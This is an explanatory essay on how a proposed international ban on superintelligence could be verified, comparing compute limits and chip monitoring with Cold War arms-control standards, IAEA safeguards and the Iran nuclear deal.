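# Adequate verification and breakout time for a ban on superintelligence

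## What would a superintelligence ban forbid, and how could compliance be checked?

A superintelligence ban is a proposed international agreement under which states would neither build artificial superintelligence (ASI) nor let anyone on their territory build it. Superintelligence means AI that is substantially better than humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, including AI research. Supporters of a ban mostly fear that nobody could control such a system and that a single project could do irreversible harm worldwide. States that signed would therefore want to verify each other's compliance through methods such as inspections, declarations, satellite images and intelligence work.

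No ban on superintelligence is in force in December 2026. Tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed an October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition until there was broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be built safely and strong public support for building it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) then set out how a prohibition might work in practice, but conceded that the political will for it did not exist. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that by September 2026 legislators in the United States and Britain had proposed bills to ban superintelligence. More than 70 British MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back the British bill, proposed by the MP Alex Sobel, but the government answered that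 a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

Governments have called for more than they have committed to. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the leaders' calls that September for pacing and coordination but asked for practical solutions. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026), his colleague at the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, responded similarly to a joint statement by heads of state, asking for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments not to wait for another warning shot.

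On November 23 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Such a framework need not include a ban. Two weeks earlier six countries and ten companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no common limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. Neither the United States nor China, where most frontier AI development happens, signed. A ban without them would mainly bind states that are not competing to build frontier AI.

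### The units of measurement

The most capable AI systems of the 2020s are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Engineers set these values automatically with a training run, a computation that processes large amounts of data and gradually adjusts the parameters until the system performs well. Pre-training is the long initial run on general data. Post-training is any later run that alters the model, for instance to suit it to a particular kind of task.

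FLOP stands for floating-point operation, one piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication, and the total FLOP in a training run measures its size. An AI chip is a processor designed mainly for this arithmetic. Because chips differ in speed, drafters count them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a chip that performs about 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. A cluster with fewer H100-equivalents takes longer to perform the same number of FLOP, but it can still complete a large run if it operates long enough without interruption.

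### Why inspectors would watch inputs

Superintelligence is hard to ban because it is a property of a finished system. Unlike missiles, which inspectors can count before they are fired, a half-trained AI cannot be examined to see what it will be able to do. Even its developers cannot predict this with confidence. Tests might reveal the capability once training has ended, but by then the ban has failed. Scher and colleagues write that they would have preferred to limit capability, but they settled for limiting computation because it was a proxy that inspectors could measure.

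Their agreement defines superintelligence as any AI with enough superhuman cognitive ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could test for that, so the agreement also presumes that anyone who develops AI without authorisation and beyond the agreed limits is trying to build superintelligence. An inspector then has to establish only whether a run exceeded a certain size. As a result, a large but harmless run counts as a violation, while a small run may break no rule even if an unusually good method makes it dangerous.

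Chips are the easiest input to AI to monitor because they are expensive and specialised, frontier training takes thousands of them, and few firms can make them. MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter account of the same draft, notes that Nvidia designs most AI chips and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates them on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes two ways to track chips already in use. Inspectors can visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave, which could start immediately but requires physical access. Alternatively, mechanisms on the chips could attest their location remotely. Scher and colleagues think the most relevant estimate is that on-chip mechanisms robust enough to withstand a capable state would take two to five years to develop, so their draft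 relies on inspectors at data centres.

Inspectors cannot tell what a chip is computing from its location alone. They also need chip-use verification, which distinguishes permitted work, such as running an existing model for customers, from forbidden training.

Research is much harder to inspect, but a ban on large training runs has to address it. Researchers keep finding methods that give the same capability for less computation, and this algorithmic progress has historically cut the FLOP needed for a given capability about threefold each year. At that pace, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would after three years permit an AI that would have needed 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP when the ban was signed. Single discoveries can also bring large savings with little warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind current language models, alone brought a 7.2-fold saving.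 They expect the small size of the field to help somewhat, because they estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people are able to contribute, few enough for interviews, whistleblower schemes and intelligence services to cover. It is much less clear that this would work against a government hiding its own researchers than against a company.

### The MIRI draft: a halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, published this draft in November 2025. It is the most detailed text of an outright halt, which its authors think might have to last for decades. The main limits are these:

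| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training run up to 10^22 FLOP | Free, with no report |
| Training run from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval by US and Chinese inspectors on site, listed methods only |
| Training run above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP, including on models older than the agreement | Prohibited |
| Cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed only in declared and monitored facilities |

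These numbers are best guesses, but they are consistent with each other. Sixteen H100s running at 8-bit precision, which doubles their speed, and at half of their theoretical capacity perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. The owner of an undeclared cluster at this limit could pass the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP unnoticed in 7.3 days, but would need two years to reach the outright prohibition at 10^24 FLOP. Ten thousand H100s under the same conditions would reach it in about 28 hours. Much of the draft is therefore about finding clusters.

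States would have 120 days to locate their chips and bring every cluster above the limit into declared sites. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to where they are installed, and any site where they could not verify chip use would have to shut down. The draft would also restrict research into more efficient training of general-purpose AI, faster AI chips and training spread across many locations, all of which could defeat the monitoring of clusters.

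An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, gave that role to an international agency under a council of fifteen states that could order an inspection by majority vote. The newer arrangement reflects which states hold power. It also seems to let either government refuse a short-notice inspection of its own sites, and the newer draft commits both to verifying compliance independently with their own intelligence services.

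The draft would let existing AI models stay in use, and this is now its most outdated part. Scher and colleagues wrote that their plan would be enough if governments adopted it at the time, and that the halt had to come before anyone trained an AI able to automate much of AI research. After that point, governments would need more invasive measures to control the running of models as well as their training. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview from July 2026, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave the end of 2028 as his median date for full automation of AI research. If he is roughly right, negotiators have about two years before the draft needs to be redesigned.

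### Plan A: a slowdown under a rising ceiling

Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that proposes an alternative to a halt in its scenario *AI 2040* (July 2026). The group presents the scenario, called "Plan A", as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this a "verified slowdown", as quoted in Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). Plan A is thus a temporary ban, but while it lasts it raises the same verification problem, because each government must be sure that the other is not secretly running ahead.

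Neither side has to trust the other. *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains that the two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through customer records and other evidence, and move an estimated 98.5 per cent of them into licensed data centres that the other side may audit. The monitoring devices would take a year or two to get ready. 80,000 Hours estimates that the hardware would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre.

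Under Plan A, AI development continues inside the audited sites. Both countries raise a shared ceiling on capability at the same rate, then pause in the mid-2030s at AI that matches the best human experts, and use that AI to work out how to make anything stronger safe. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes how companies must publish their research and a joint Consortium rules on which new algorithms are too dangerous to use. The MIRI draft stops the scale of training from growing and halts the relevant research, whereas Plan A lets the stock of chips keep growing while the Consortium restricts software.

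Under Plan A, unlike under a halt, a secret project to cheat could read the published methods and would start from AI already close to the forbidden level. In a discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*, a member of the group that wrote the scenario accepts that algorithms would spread to covert projects but replies that computing power would not, which is why the plan lets the number of chips grow under audit and slows algorithmic progress. The group also describes a stricter halt, Plan S, which one member has written might even be better than Plan A. The group puts the chance that anything like Plan A happens at 5 to 20 per cent.

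### Three times and one inequality

No system of inspection catches everything, so a ban needs some measure of what is good enough. Arms controllers have used one since the Cold War. Verification is adequate if the other parties would detect a significant violation in time to respond and deny the violator its benefit. A significant violation is a breach large enough to change the security of the other parties, as opposed to a late declaration or a miscounted rack of chips. For a superintelligence ban the test comes down to three lengths of time:

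- **Breakout time** runs from the start of a violation to the forbidden capability, here superintelligence.
- **Detection time** runs from the start of a violation until other parties have evidence they are willing to act on.
- **Response time** runs from that evidence until they have stopped or offset the violation.

Adequate verification requires that

*detection time + response time < breakout time.*

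The warning window is breakout time minus response time. It is the longest that detection can take and still leave other states enough time to stop the project. Suppose a secret project needs 24 months and other states need nine months to stop it (both figures are invented). They must then detect it within 15 months. Detection counts only once governments believe the evidence, so rumours in the tenth month would not be enough if governments did not believe them until the sixteenth.

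Most provisions of the two designs affect one of these times. Limits on chips and research lengthen breakout time. Declared sites, audits and whistleblower protections speed up detection, and agreed procedures speed up the response. According to MIRI, a state under the draft would have five days to answer an inquiry about a suspected breach, and the other parties could then impose sanctions and, in extreme cases, take cyber or military action against the facility.

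The inequality also applies when a state breaks out openly. A covert project, which a state runs in secret while appearing to comply, has to stay hidden for most of the breakout time. In an overt breakout, a government leaves or defies the agreement and races, so detection takes almost no time and only the response has to fit within the breakout time. The chips that both designs leave in existence are a liability in this case. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a state with chips at hand might break out quickly, whereas one that had to rebuild the whole industry might need a decade or more. They kept the chips so that people could go on using existing AI.

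Plan A carries more of this risk, since its stock of computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and a hundredfold again by 2040. By the AI Futures Project's own estimate, ten times the computing power makes a runaway burst of AI progress five times faster. Forethought calculates from this that if the deal collapsed in 2033, a burst that would have lasted a year before that growth would take about two weeks. Under Plan A, the newer chips would have to be destroyed within those two weeks, either with kill switches held by the rival or by attacking new data centres placed in third countries, where an attack need not start a war.

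## What does arms control mean by adequate verification?

The rule that detection and response together must take less time than breakout comes from American debates about nuclear treaties in the 1970s and 1980s. Verification had been a less pressing question in earlier agreements. The 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere needed no inspectors because Washington and Moscow could both detect such tests from far away. The question became more pressing with the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in 1969, because they dealt with weapons on which both countries depended. In *The politics of verification*, a chapter of a 1985 book for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, the physicist Allan Krass described how American officials then had to decide how much verification was enough.

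### From "adequate" to "effective"

Under Presidents Nixon, Ford and Carter, according to SIPRI, an arms control treaty was adequately verifiable if American intelligence would detect any Soviet cheating that posed a significant military risk early enough for the United States to respond effectively. Nixon used the phrase "adequately verifiable" in his instructions to the SALT negotiators. In 1977 Congress wrote "adequate verification" into the law governing the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The House of Representatives had suggested "effective", but the Senate thought "adequate" was less ambiguous.

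Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, defended the SALT II treaty with an argument he called a "double bind". He said the United States would notice in time if the Soviet Union cheated on a scale large enough to matter, while cheating small enough to hide would bring no military gain and still carry a political risk. This worked because both arsenals were already so large that only a big, and therefore visible, effort could change the balance between them. Brown was in effect making an empirical claim about nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and it may not hold for other technologies.

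Negotiators also picked limits that they could check. SALT I capped missile launchers instead of missiles or warheads, which the Congressional Research Service (1982) attributed partly to the limits of monitoring. The United States and the Soviet Union then put more warheads on each launcher. MIRI's proposed limit on training computation is a similar compromise, and better algorithms would erode it by letting developers train more capable models with the same amount of computation.

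The Reagan administration brought back the word "effective". Eugene Rostow, its first arms control director, still wanted timely detection of real threats, but he also wanted provisions that would make ambiguous situations less likely. Krass thought the new word was mostly a symbolic break with earlier presidents, because someone still had to decide how much ambiguity to accept. He was right about the wording, since the definition Reagan's adviser gave the Senate in 1988 is very close to the one from the 1970s. Verification practice changed much more. SALT had relied on satellites and other remote monitoring, whereas Reagan's treaty put American inspectors inside Soviet missile bases and at the gates of a missile factory.

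### Nitze's definition

That adviser was Paul Nitze, and the treaty was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987. It abolished all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Hafemeister's *Presidential Report to the Congress* quotes Nitze at the ratification hearings. If the other side went beyond the treaty's limits "in any militarily significant way", Nitze said, the United States had to be able to detect this "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit".

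By this definition, how much a breach matters depends on its effect on security, whichever clause it breaks. In 1993 the US government reported six Soviet violations of the INF Treaty. For example, the Soviet army had failed to remove two missiles from a base, and Soviet officials had refused for ten days to let Americans x-ray missiles leaving a factory. Hafemeister, a physicist who had worked on arms control for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, judged that none of the six was militarily significant and blamed most of them on sloppiness. By then the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles, which could have carried 3,154 warheads.

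In a speech of December 1987, reproduced in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988), Nitze conceded that the Soviet Union might hide a missile somewhere on its territory. But he said it could not flight-test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain bases for them without the United States noticing. *INF treaty safeguards unprecedented* (Belcher, 1988) reported Nitze's testimony that a significant secret force was possible only "at great cost and risk, and with steadily decreasing reliability".

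This part of his case applies poorly to AI. A missile that nobody can test becomes less trustworthy each year, but a trained model stored on a disk does not decay. Better algorithms would also make a hidden stock of chips more useful over time, even if some of the chips failed. A covert project would still need to test its models, but it could do so inside the building where it trained them. Inspectors would therefore have fewer chances to catch later what they had missed at first.

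Detection also has to come early enough for governments to act on it. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies this requirement to a hypothetical agreement under which the US and China would declare large training runs. If monitors discovered a forbidden run only after the violator had trained and copied the model, he writes, the discovery would come too late to serve as a warning.

The last part of the definition, denying the benefit, was easier to satisfy with missiles. A state could answer a violation by building more weapons of its own. NATO did something like this in 1979, when it decided to deploy new missiles in response to the Soviet SS-20 while offering to negotiate. Under a superintelligence ban, the equivalent response would be to race to build superintelligence. If supporters of a ban are right that nobody could control such a system, building a second one would not deny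 the violator any benefit. The response would then have to stop the violator's project, which is a narrower and probably harder task than offsetting it.

Nitze also counted on deterrence, since a state that expects others to detect and respond to a violation has less reason to try one. The official treaty summary held by the Reagan Library (1988) lists deterrence as an aim of verification, along with confidence in the agreement and timely detection. At the 1992 hearings on the START treaty, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, Secretary of State James Baker repeated Nitze's definition but added that verification should also reveal patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate risk. Baker's addition seems especially relevant to chips, because a government could assemble a large cluster from many diversions that would each look trivial.

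### How much is enough?

The standard deliberately allows some cheating to go undetected. One reason is that evidence can prove a violation but never complete compliance, because something may always remain hidden. Another is that more sensitive monitoring produces more false alarms, which governments then have to investigate and argue about. A third is that inspection is reciprocal. In his speech, Nitze said that only inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal, would offer hope of a guarantee against hidden missiles, and that the United States did not want to give Soviet inspectors the same access.

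Somebody then has to decide how much undetected cheating is acceptable. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency named four considerations: how hostile the parties were, how much risk a violation would pose, how easily the others could respond, and what political benefits the treaty would bring. Better sensors cannot answer these questions. In 1976 the agency defended the Biological Weapons Convention, which provided for little more than consultation between the parties, by arguing that biological weapons were of doubtful military use. Moscow did not share that view, and was by then building a large secret programme. A judgement that a violation would not matter can therefore be wrong even when everyone knows that inspection is weak.

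Negotiators made the same kind of judgement in the talks on a complete nuclear test ban. Seismographs could not always distinguish underground explosions from earthquakes, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. At first it held that any unidentified event should be open to inspection. According to SIPRI, it later asked for 20 inspections a year, then between 10 and 20, then eight, and by early 1963 seven, with a secret fallback of six. By then the Soviet Union had moved from none to three.

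Washington insisted throughout that the number of inspections was a technical question, while Moscow called it political. Better seismology explains part of the American retreat from 20, but it is hard to see how it could explain the difference between Washington's public figure of seven and its secret figure of six. A growing number of American experts also thought three inspections would be enough to deter cheating. Daley concludes that both governments' figures expressed political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept.

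The treaty that the two countries signed later in 1963 left out underground tests, so it required no on-site inspections, and both countries went on testing underground. The gap of four inspections a year was not the only obstacle to a complete test ban. The sides also disagreed about how inspections would work, and Krass thought they were much further apart than the difference in numbers implied. But a government that holds out for more certainty is also choosing to go without the agreement in the meantime, as Brown pointed out to a senator who objected to the word "adequately". The senator asked whether Mrs Brown would be happy to hear that her husband had been adequately faithful, and Brown answered that it would depend on the alternative.

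For a superintelligence ban, the equivalent argument would be about how small an undeclared training run inspectors must be able to find, how quickly, and with what probability. Engineers can estimate what a given verification system would miss, but governments would have to decide whether those gaps are acceptable. Opponents of the ban could cite any conceivable evasion as proof that it can't be verified.

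### The critics' case

Governments that decide which violations are significant can decide that none are. In *The Verification Issue*, a paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American research institute, Dewey (1987) argued that this had happened in the 1970s. According to the paper, officials had accepted weaker verification because they assumed that the mere possibility of detection would deter violations and that any secret gain would be insignificant. The paper's main counterexamples were the SS-25, a mobile long-range missile that the Reagan administration said broke SALT II, and a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia.

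The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country and facing outwards, so that neither side could use them to guide a national missile defence. The Krasnoyarsk radar stood about 465 miles from the nearest border and faced inwards across Soviet territory. According to Dewey, it went undetected for about 18 months because American intelligence did not know to look there. The United States raised its complaints in the joint commission set up for such disputes, but achieved little. The Heritage Foundation's *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* charged more broadly that the United States had failed since 1961 to react effectively to Soviet violations and had let Moscow keep what it gained from them.

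Some critics went further and treated every breach as important. According to SIPRI, they reasoned that small violations show whether a state can be trusted, and that ignoring them invites larger ones. Others started from the assumption that Moscow was cheating. Their favourite saying was "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden". This is true by definition, so no inspection could refute it. Krass replied that no treaty could meet a demand for proof that nobody is cheating.

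The evidence about the radar favours the defenders of the standard. Hafemeister agrees that the radar was a clear violation but says it would not have contributed significantly to shooting down American missiles. The critics seem to have a stronger case about the response. Nitze's definition requires an effective response as well as detection, and a complaint that changes nothing is not effective. The critics also identified a conflict of interest, because the officials who judge whether a breach is significant often belong to a government that wants the treaty to survive.

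Political pressure can also produce false accusations. In 1987 six American agencies split evenly over whether the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the 150-kiloton limit on underground tests. President Reagan broke the tie and charged the Soviet Union with a likely violation. The dispute was about how much the rock under the Soviet test site changed the seismic signal. Hafemeister, then the State Department's technical lead on the subject, recalls that the correction used for this effect was much too low. After direct measurements at the site in 1988, President George H. W. Bush withdrew the charge in 1990. Hafemeister believes the accusation was partly a way to resist Gorbachev's call for a complete test ban.

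Neither side of this dispute could offer certainty. The Heritage paper accepted that no ban on chemical weapons could be completely verifiable. In SIPRI's *Conclusion*, the final chapter of his book, Krass argued that military significance was still the only workable standard, because a system that treats every irregularity as equally serious would not survive the quarrels it caused. Agreeing in advance what counts as significant and what the consequences will be, as Daley proposes for AI, would partly answer the critics. MIRI's draft does some of this by presuming that unauthorised developers are seeking superintelligence. Such rules would make it harder for officials to explain away an awkward discovery, although they could still dispute the evidence.

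### Why the standard tightens near zero

Large arsenals made the 1970s standard permissive. SIPRI describes a proposal to stop the production of material for nuclear weapons, under which verification would be adequate if it could detect secret production greater than a tenth of the American stockpile over ten years. A violator could therefore produce about one per cent of the stockpile each year, enough for at least 1,000 nuclear weapons, without reliable detection. Brown remarked that a president who called this adequate would probably make the front page of the *New York Times*.

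The same amount of cheating matters much more when the permitted number is small. Suppose two rivals may each keep a certain number of warheads, and one secretly keeps 50 more. Suppose also that an advantage becomes significant at ten per cent of the permitted force, a figure borrowed from that proposal.

| Warheads permitted to each side | Violator's total with 50 hidden | Advantage over the rival | Hidden warheads that would be significant |
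|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5,050 | 1 per cent | 500 |
| 500 | 550 | 10 per cent | 50 |
| 50 | 100 | 100 per cent | 5 |
| 0 | 50 | Sole nuclear power | 1 |

If each side had 5,000 warheads, inspectors could miss all 50 without much harm, because the rival could still retaliate with its existing arsenal and would hardly need to respond. If no warheads were permitted, the 50 would give the violator a monopoly, and the rival would have to build new warheads before it could answer in kind. The test is therefore harder to pass under a ban, because inspectors must detect a smaller violation and the rival needs longer to respond. How much harder depends on how quickly the rival could rebuild and what a state could achieve with 50 warheads.

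People who disagree about disarmament accept this argument. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* (2010) opposed the New START treaty, which lowered the limit on deployed long-range warheads from the 6,000 allowed under START to 1,550. It argued in part that inspection should have become stricter because cheating brings more leverage as forces shrink. It also noted that supporters of abolishing nuclear weapons wanted stricter inspection at lower numbers too.

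In SIPRI's *Conclusion*, however, Krass denied any necessary connection between the size of arsenals and the amount of verification required, because he expected states to disarm only as they became less suspicious of each other. That is plausible when better relations drive disarmament. But a superintelligence ban would more likely come from fear of the technology, between governments that still distrusted each other, so it could not count on declining suspicion to reduce the need for verification.

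A complete ban makes evidence of a violation easier to interpret, though it also makes an undetected violation more serious. Dewey gives the example of a Soviet proposal that would have left each side 100 warheads on intermediate-range missiles, which for the Soviet Union meant about 33 SS-20s. An inspector who found an SS-20 would have had to work out whether it was one of those permitted, whereas under a ban a single missile would prove a violation. Nitze likewise explained that START needed more extensive monitoring than the INF Treaty because START would limit weapons instead of banning them.

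A superintelligence ban would have all the drawbacks of a complete ban but only some of the benefits. Both MIRI's draft and Plan A would leave many chips in use, so an inspector in a data centre would usually find equipment that was legal to own. MIRI's draft keeps some of the clarity of a complete ban by making any undeclared cluster above its size limit a violation in itself.

The INF Treaty also shows that states can tolerate some undetected violations if they have other weapons in reserve. In early 1990, East Germany announced that it was destroying its SS-23 missiles, a type that the treaty abolished. This was how the United States first learned that 72 of them were in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria. Moscow said that it had transferred the missiles before the treaty took effect, but Washington found a probable violation. By Nitze's count, NATO would still have about 4,000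 nuclear warheads in Europe after the INF missiles were gone, so a few dozen undeclared missiles could not be decisive. States that had all given up superintelligence would have no comparable reserve if one of them built it.

Daley argues that some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting that they were equal and vulnerable, but that an AI race that might end in a lasting monopoly may offer no such basis for restraint. Krass observed that arguments about nuclear verification were often really about whether a small military advantage mattered. Likewise, someone who expects a small lead in AI to fade would reasonably accept much looser verification than someone who expects the first superintelligence to be uncontrollable or decisive.

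Brown's double bind could still hold for superintelligence if any project capable of building it needed enough chips, power and people that other states would certainly notice. If a much smaller project could succeed, some violations would be both decisive and easy to hide, and the reasoning used to judge SALT's verification adequate would no longer apply.

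## How did nuclear agreements turn breakout time into inspection rules?

Cold War governments judged for themselves whether they would detect a violation in time. Nuclear safeguards, the checks that keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons, are the only field in which inspectors have turned that judgement into a timetable. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, carries out these checks. Its technical aim is to detect in time if a state diverts "significant quantities" of nuclear material, and to deter states from trying. The agency therefore had to define a significant quantity and decide how quickly it must detect a diversion.

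### Kilograms and inspection dates

Uranium-235 is the form of uranium that can sustain a nuclear explosion. It makes up less than one per cent of natural uranium, so a state that wants a uranium bomb has to enrich the material, typically to about 90 per cent. A state can also make a bomb from plutonium, which forms in reactors and has to be separated from the used fuel. The IAEA uses the term "significant quantity" for roughly the amount of material from which a state might make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing. The 2001 and 2022 editions of its safeguards glossary both set this at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, meaning uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more.

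Conversion time is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. The agency assumes that the state has already built the workshops, rehearsed with dummy parts, and made and tested everything except the nuclear core. Conversion times and the agency's goals for timely detection follow the same order:

| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
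| The same materials as oxides or other unirradiated compounds | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium below 20 per cent | 3–12 months | One year |

A timeliness goal is the longest time that the sudden loss of one significant quantity should go unnoticed, so it sets how often inspectors must check. A store of highly enriched uranium needs about twelve checks a year, used fuel four, and fresh fuel for an ordinary power reactor one. Yearly checks on highly enriched uranium oxide would be nearly useless, because a state could take 25 kg the day after an inspection and have bomb parts within three weeks, about eleven months before the inspectors came back.

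These goals are looser than the inequality for a superintelligence ban would allow. They are close to the conversion times, and longer for metal, so they leave little or no time for a response. The agency's pessimistic assumptions make up for some of this, because a state that had not finished the other components in advance would need longer, and conversion time leaves out transport and final assembly.

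Inspectors cannot measure everything in a large store, so they check a sample. Under the 2001 rules, the agency planned its samples to give either a "high" detection probability of 90 per cent or a "low" one of 20 per cent. It usually kept the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent or less. Suppose a store holds 100 identical containers, each with 5 kg of uranium-235. A thief would have to empty five to get one significant quantity. Inspectors would have to check 37 containers for a 90 per cent chance of opening at least one of the emptied containers, but only five for a 20 per cent chance.

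The agency at first applied the same criteria to every state because it assumed that any of them might have hidden conversion workshops. It now has a separate plan for each state. Its analysts identify the plausible routes to one significant quantity and set targets for each route, such as a required probability of detection within a given period. Routine inspections can be less frequent where the agency has concluded that a state has no undeclared material. It can reach that conclusion only if the state has an additional protocol, an agreement that gives the agency more information and wider access.

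The additional protocol exists because routine inspection schedules cover only declared sites. In the 1990s the International Atomic Energy Agency reformed its methods after undeclared material was found at undeclared sites in some states that had full safeguards agreements. Inspecting the declared sites more often would not necessarily have helped.

The agency also gave more weight in its overall evaluations to whether all the material was still there than to whether it had checked on time, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute (FDD 2017). That priority is reasonable if other states can still act after a late discovery, but under a superintelligence ban they might not be able to.

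### How the Iran deal bought a year

With Iran, negotiators worked in the opposite direction, first choosing how much warning they wanted and then limiting the nuclear programme enough to provide it. Iran agreed the resulting Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) in 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. "Breakout time" here meant the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, not to build the weapon itself. The negotiators wanted at least a year. Jon Wolfsthal, an official on President Obama's National Security Council, later wrote that the year was meant to give other countries time to organise a response (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production*, 2026).

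Iran enriches uranium in centrifuges, machines that spin it as a gas. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020) describes where the programme stood before an interim deal in 2013. Iran was running more than 10,000 first-generation centrifuges. It had about 200 kg of gas enriched to 20 per cent, nearly enough for one bomb after further enrichment, and enough low-enriched gas for about six more. Breakout time was two to three months. The JCPOA then imposed three main limits:

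- **Centrifuges:** Iran could enrich with only 5,060 first-generation machines for ten years.
- **Enrichment level:** Iran could not enrich above 3.67 per cent for 15 years.
- **Stockpile:** Iran could keep no more than 300 kg of gas at that level for 15 years.

The enrichment level matters so much because most of the work of enriching uranium comes at the start. Natural uranium contains about 140 other atoms for each atom of uranium-235. At 20 per cent enrichment only four remain, so a state has by then done about 90 per cent of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

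A simplified model shows how the limits combined. Suppose that enriching natural uranium into material for one bomb takes 100 units of work. A state that starts with enough 20 per cent uranium for one bomb has 10 units left, and one that starts with enough 3.67 per cent uranium has about 30. The permitted 300 kg of 3.67 per cent uranium is about a quarter of what one bomb needs, so a state that starts with it has about 83 units left. Suppose also that 1,000 centrifuges do 1.4 units a month, a rate that roughly reproduces the official estimates of breakout time.

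| Uranium in stock at the start | Work left | With 10,000 centrifuges | With 5,000 centrifuges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium only | 100 units | 7 months | 14 months |
| 300 kg at 3.67 per cent | 83 units | 6 months | 12 months |
| Enough for a bomb at 3.67 per cent | 30 units | 2 months | 4 months |
| Enough for a bomb at 20 per cent | 10 units | 3 weeks | 6 weeks |

If Iran had halved its centrifuges but kept its low-enriched stock, breakout time would have risen only from two months to four. If it had given up the stock but kept the centrifuges, breakout time would have risen to six months. Doing both raised it to a year. The deal also closed off the plutonium route. It required Iran to redesign its unfinished Arak reactor to yield less than a kilogram of plutonium a year, and barred it for 15 years from separating plutonium from used fuel.

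A one-year breakout time helps only if inspectors notice when a breakout starts, so the deal added monitoring to the ordinary safeguards. Iran began provisionally applying an additional protocol in January 2016. Inspectors also tracked the production and stocks of centrifuges, centrifuge rotors and bellows, and uranium ore concentrate (IAEA, 2025). A secret enrichment plant would have needed both centrifuges and uranium, so counting these at the source gave inspectors some chance of noticing a diversion even if they did not know where the plant was.

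### What critics said about the number

Besides producing enough enriched uranium gas for a bomb, Iran would have had to turn the gas into metal, shape a core, surround it with precisely timed explosives and probably fit the device to a missile. American intelligence estimated in 2015 that these other steps would take about a year and that Iran could do them while it was enriching. The Congressional Research Service reports that, before the deal, officials had already estimated that a complete weapon would take up to a year, even though the uranium would have taken only two to three months. On these official estimates, the JCPOA greatly lengthened the time Iran needed to produce the material but hardly changed the time it needed to build a weapon.

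The best argument for measuring breakout time by enrichment is that enrichment was the part of building a bomb that inspectors could see. FDD's *Steps to Weaponization* argues that the IAEA would notice if Iran moved its safeguarded uranium, but that Iran might then be able to finish a weapon undisturbed in deep underground sites. It adds that Iran could do most of the other work first and move the uranium perhaps two months before the weapon was finished. If so, other states would have been wise to treat the last visible step as their deadline. The Arms Control Association agreed that the later work would be easier to hide, but warned that such a deadline could also be used to justify a military strike. It pointed out that a single untested bomb would be of little use to Iran, and that building several would take longer.

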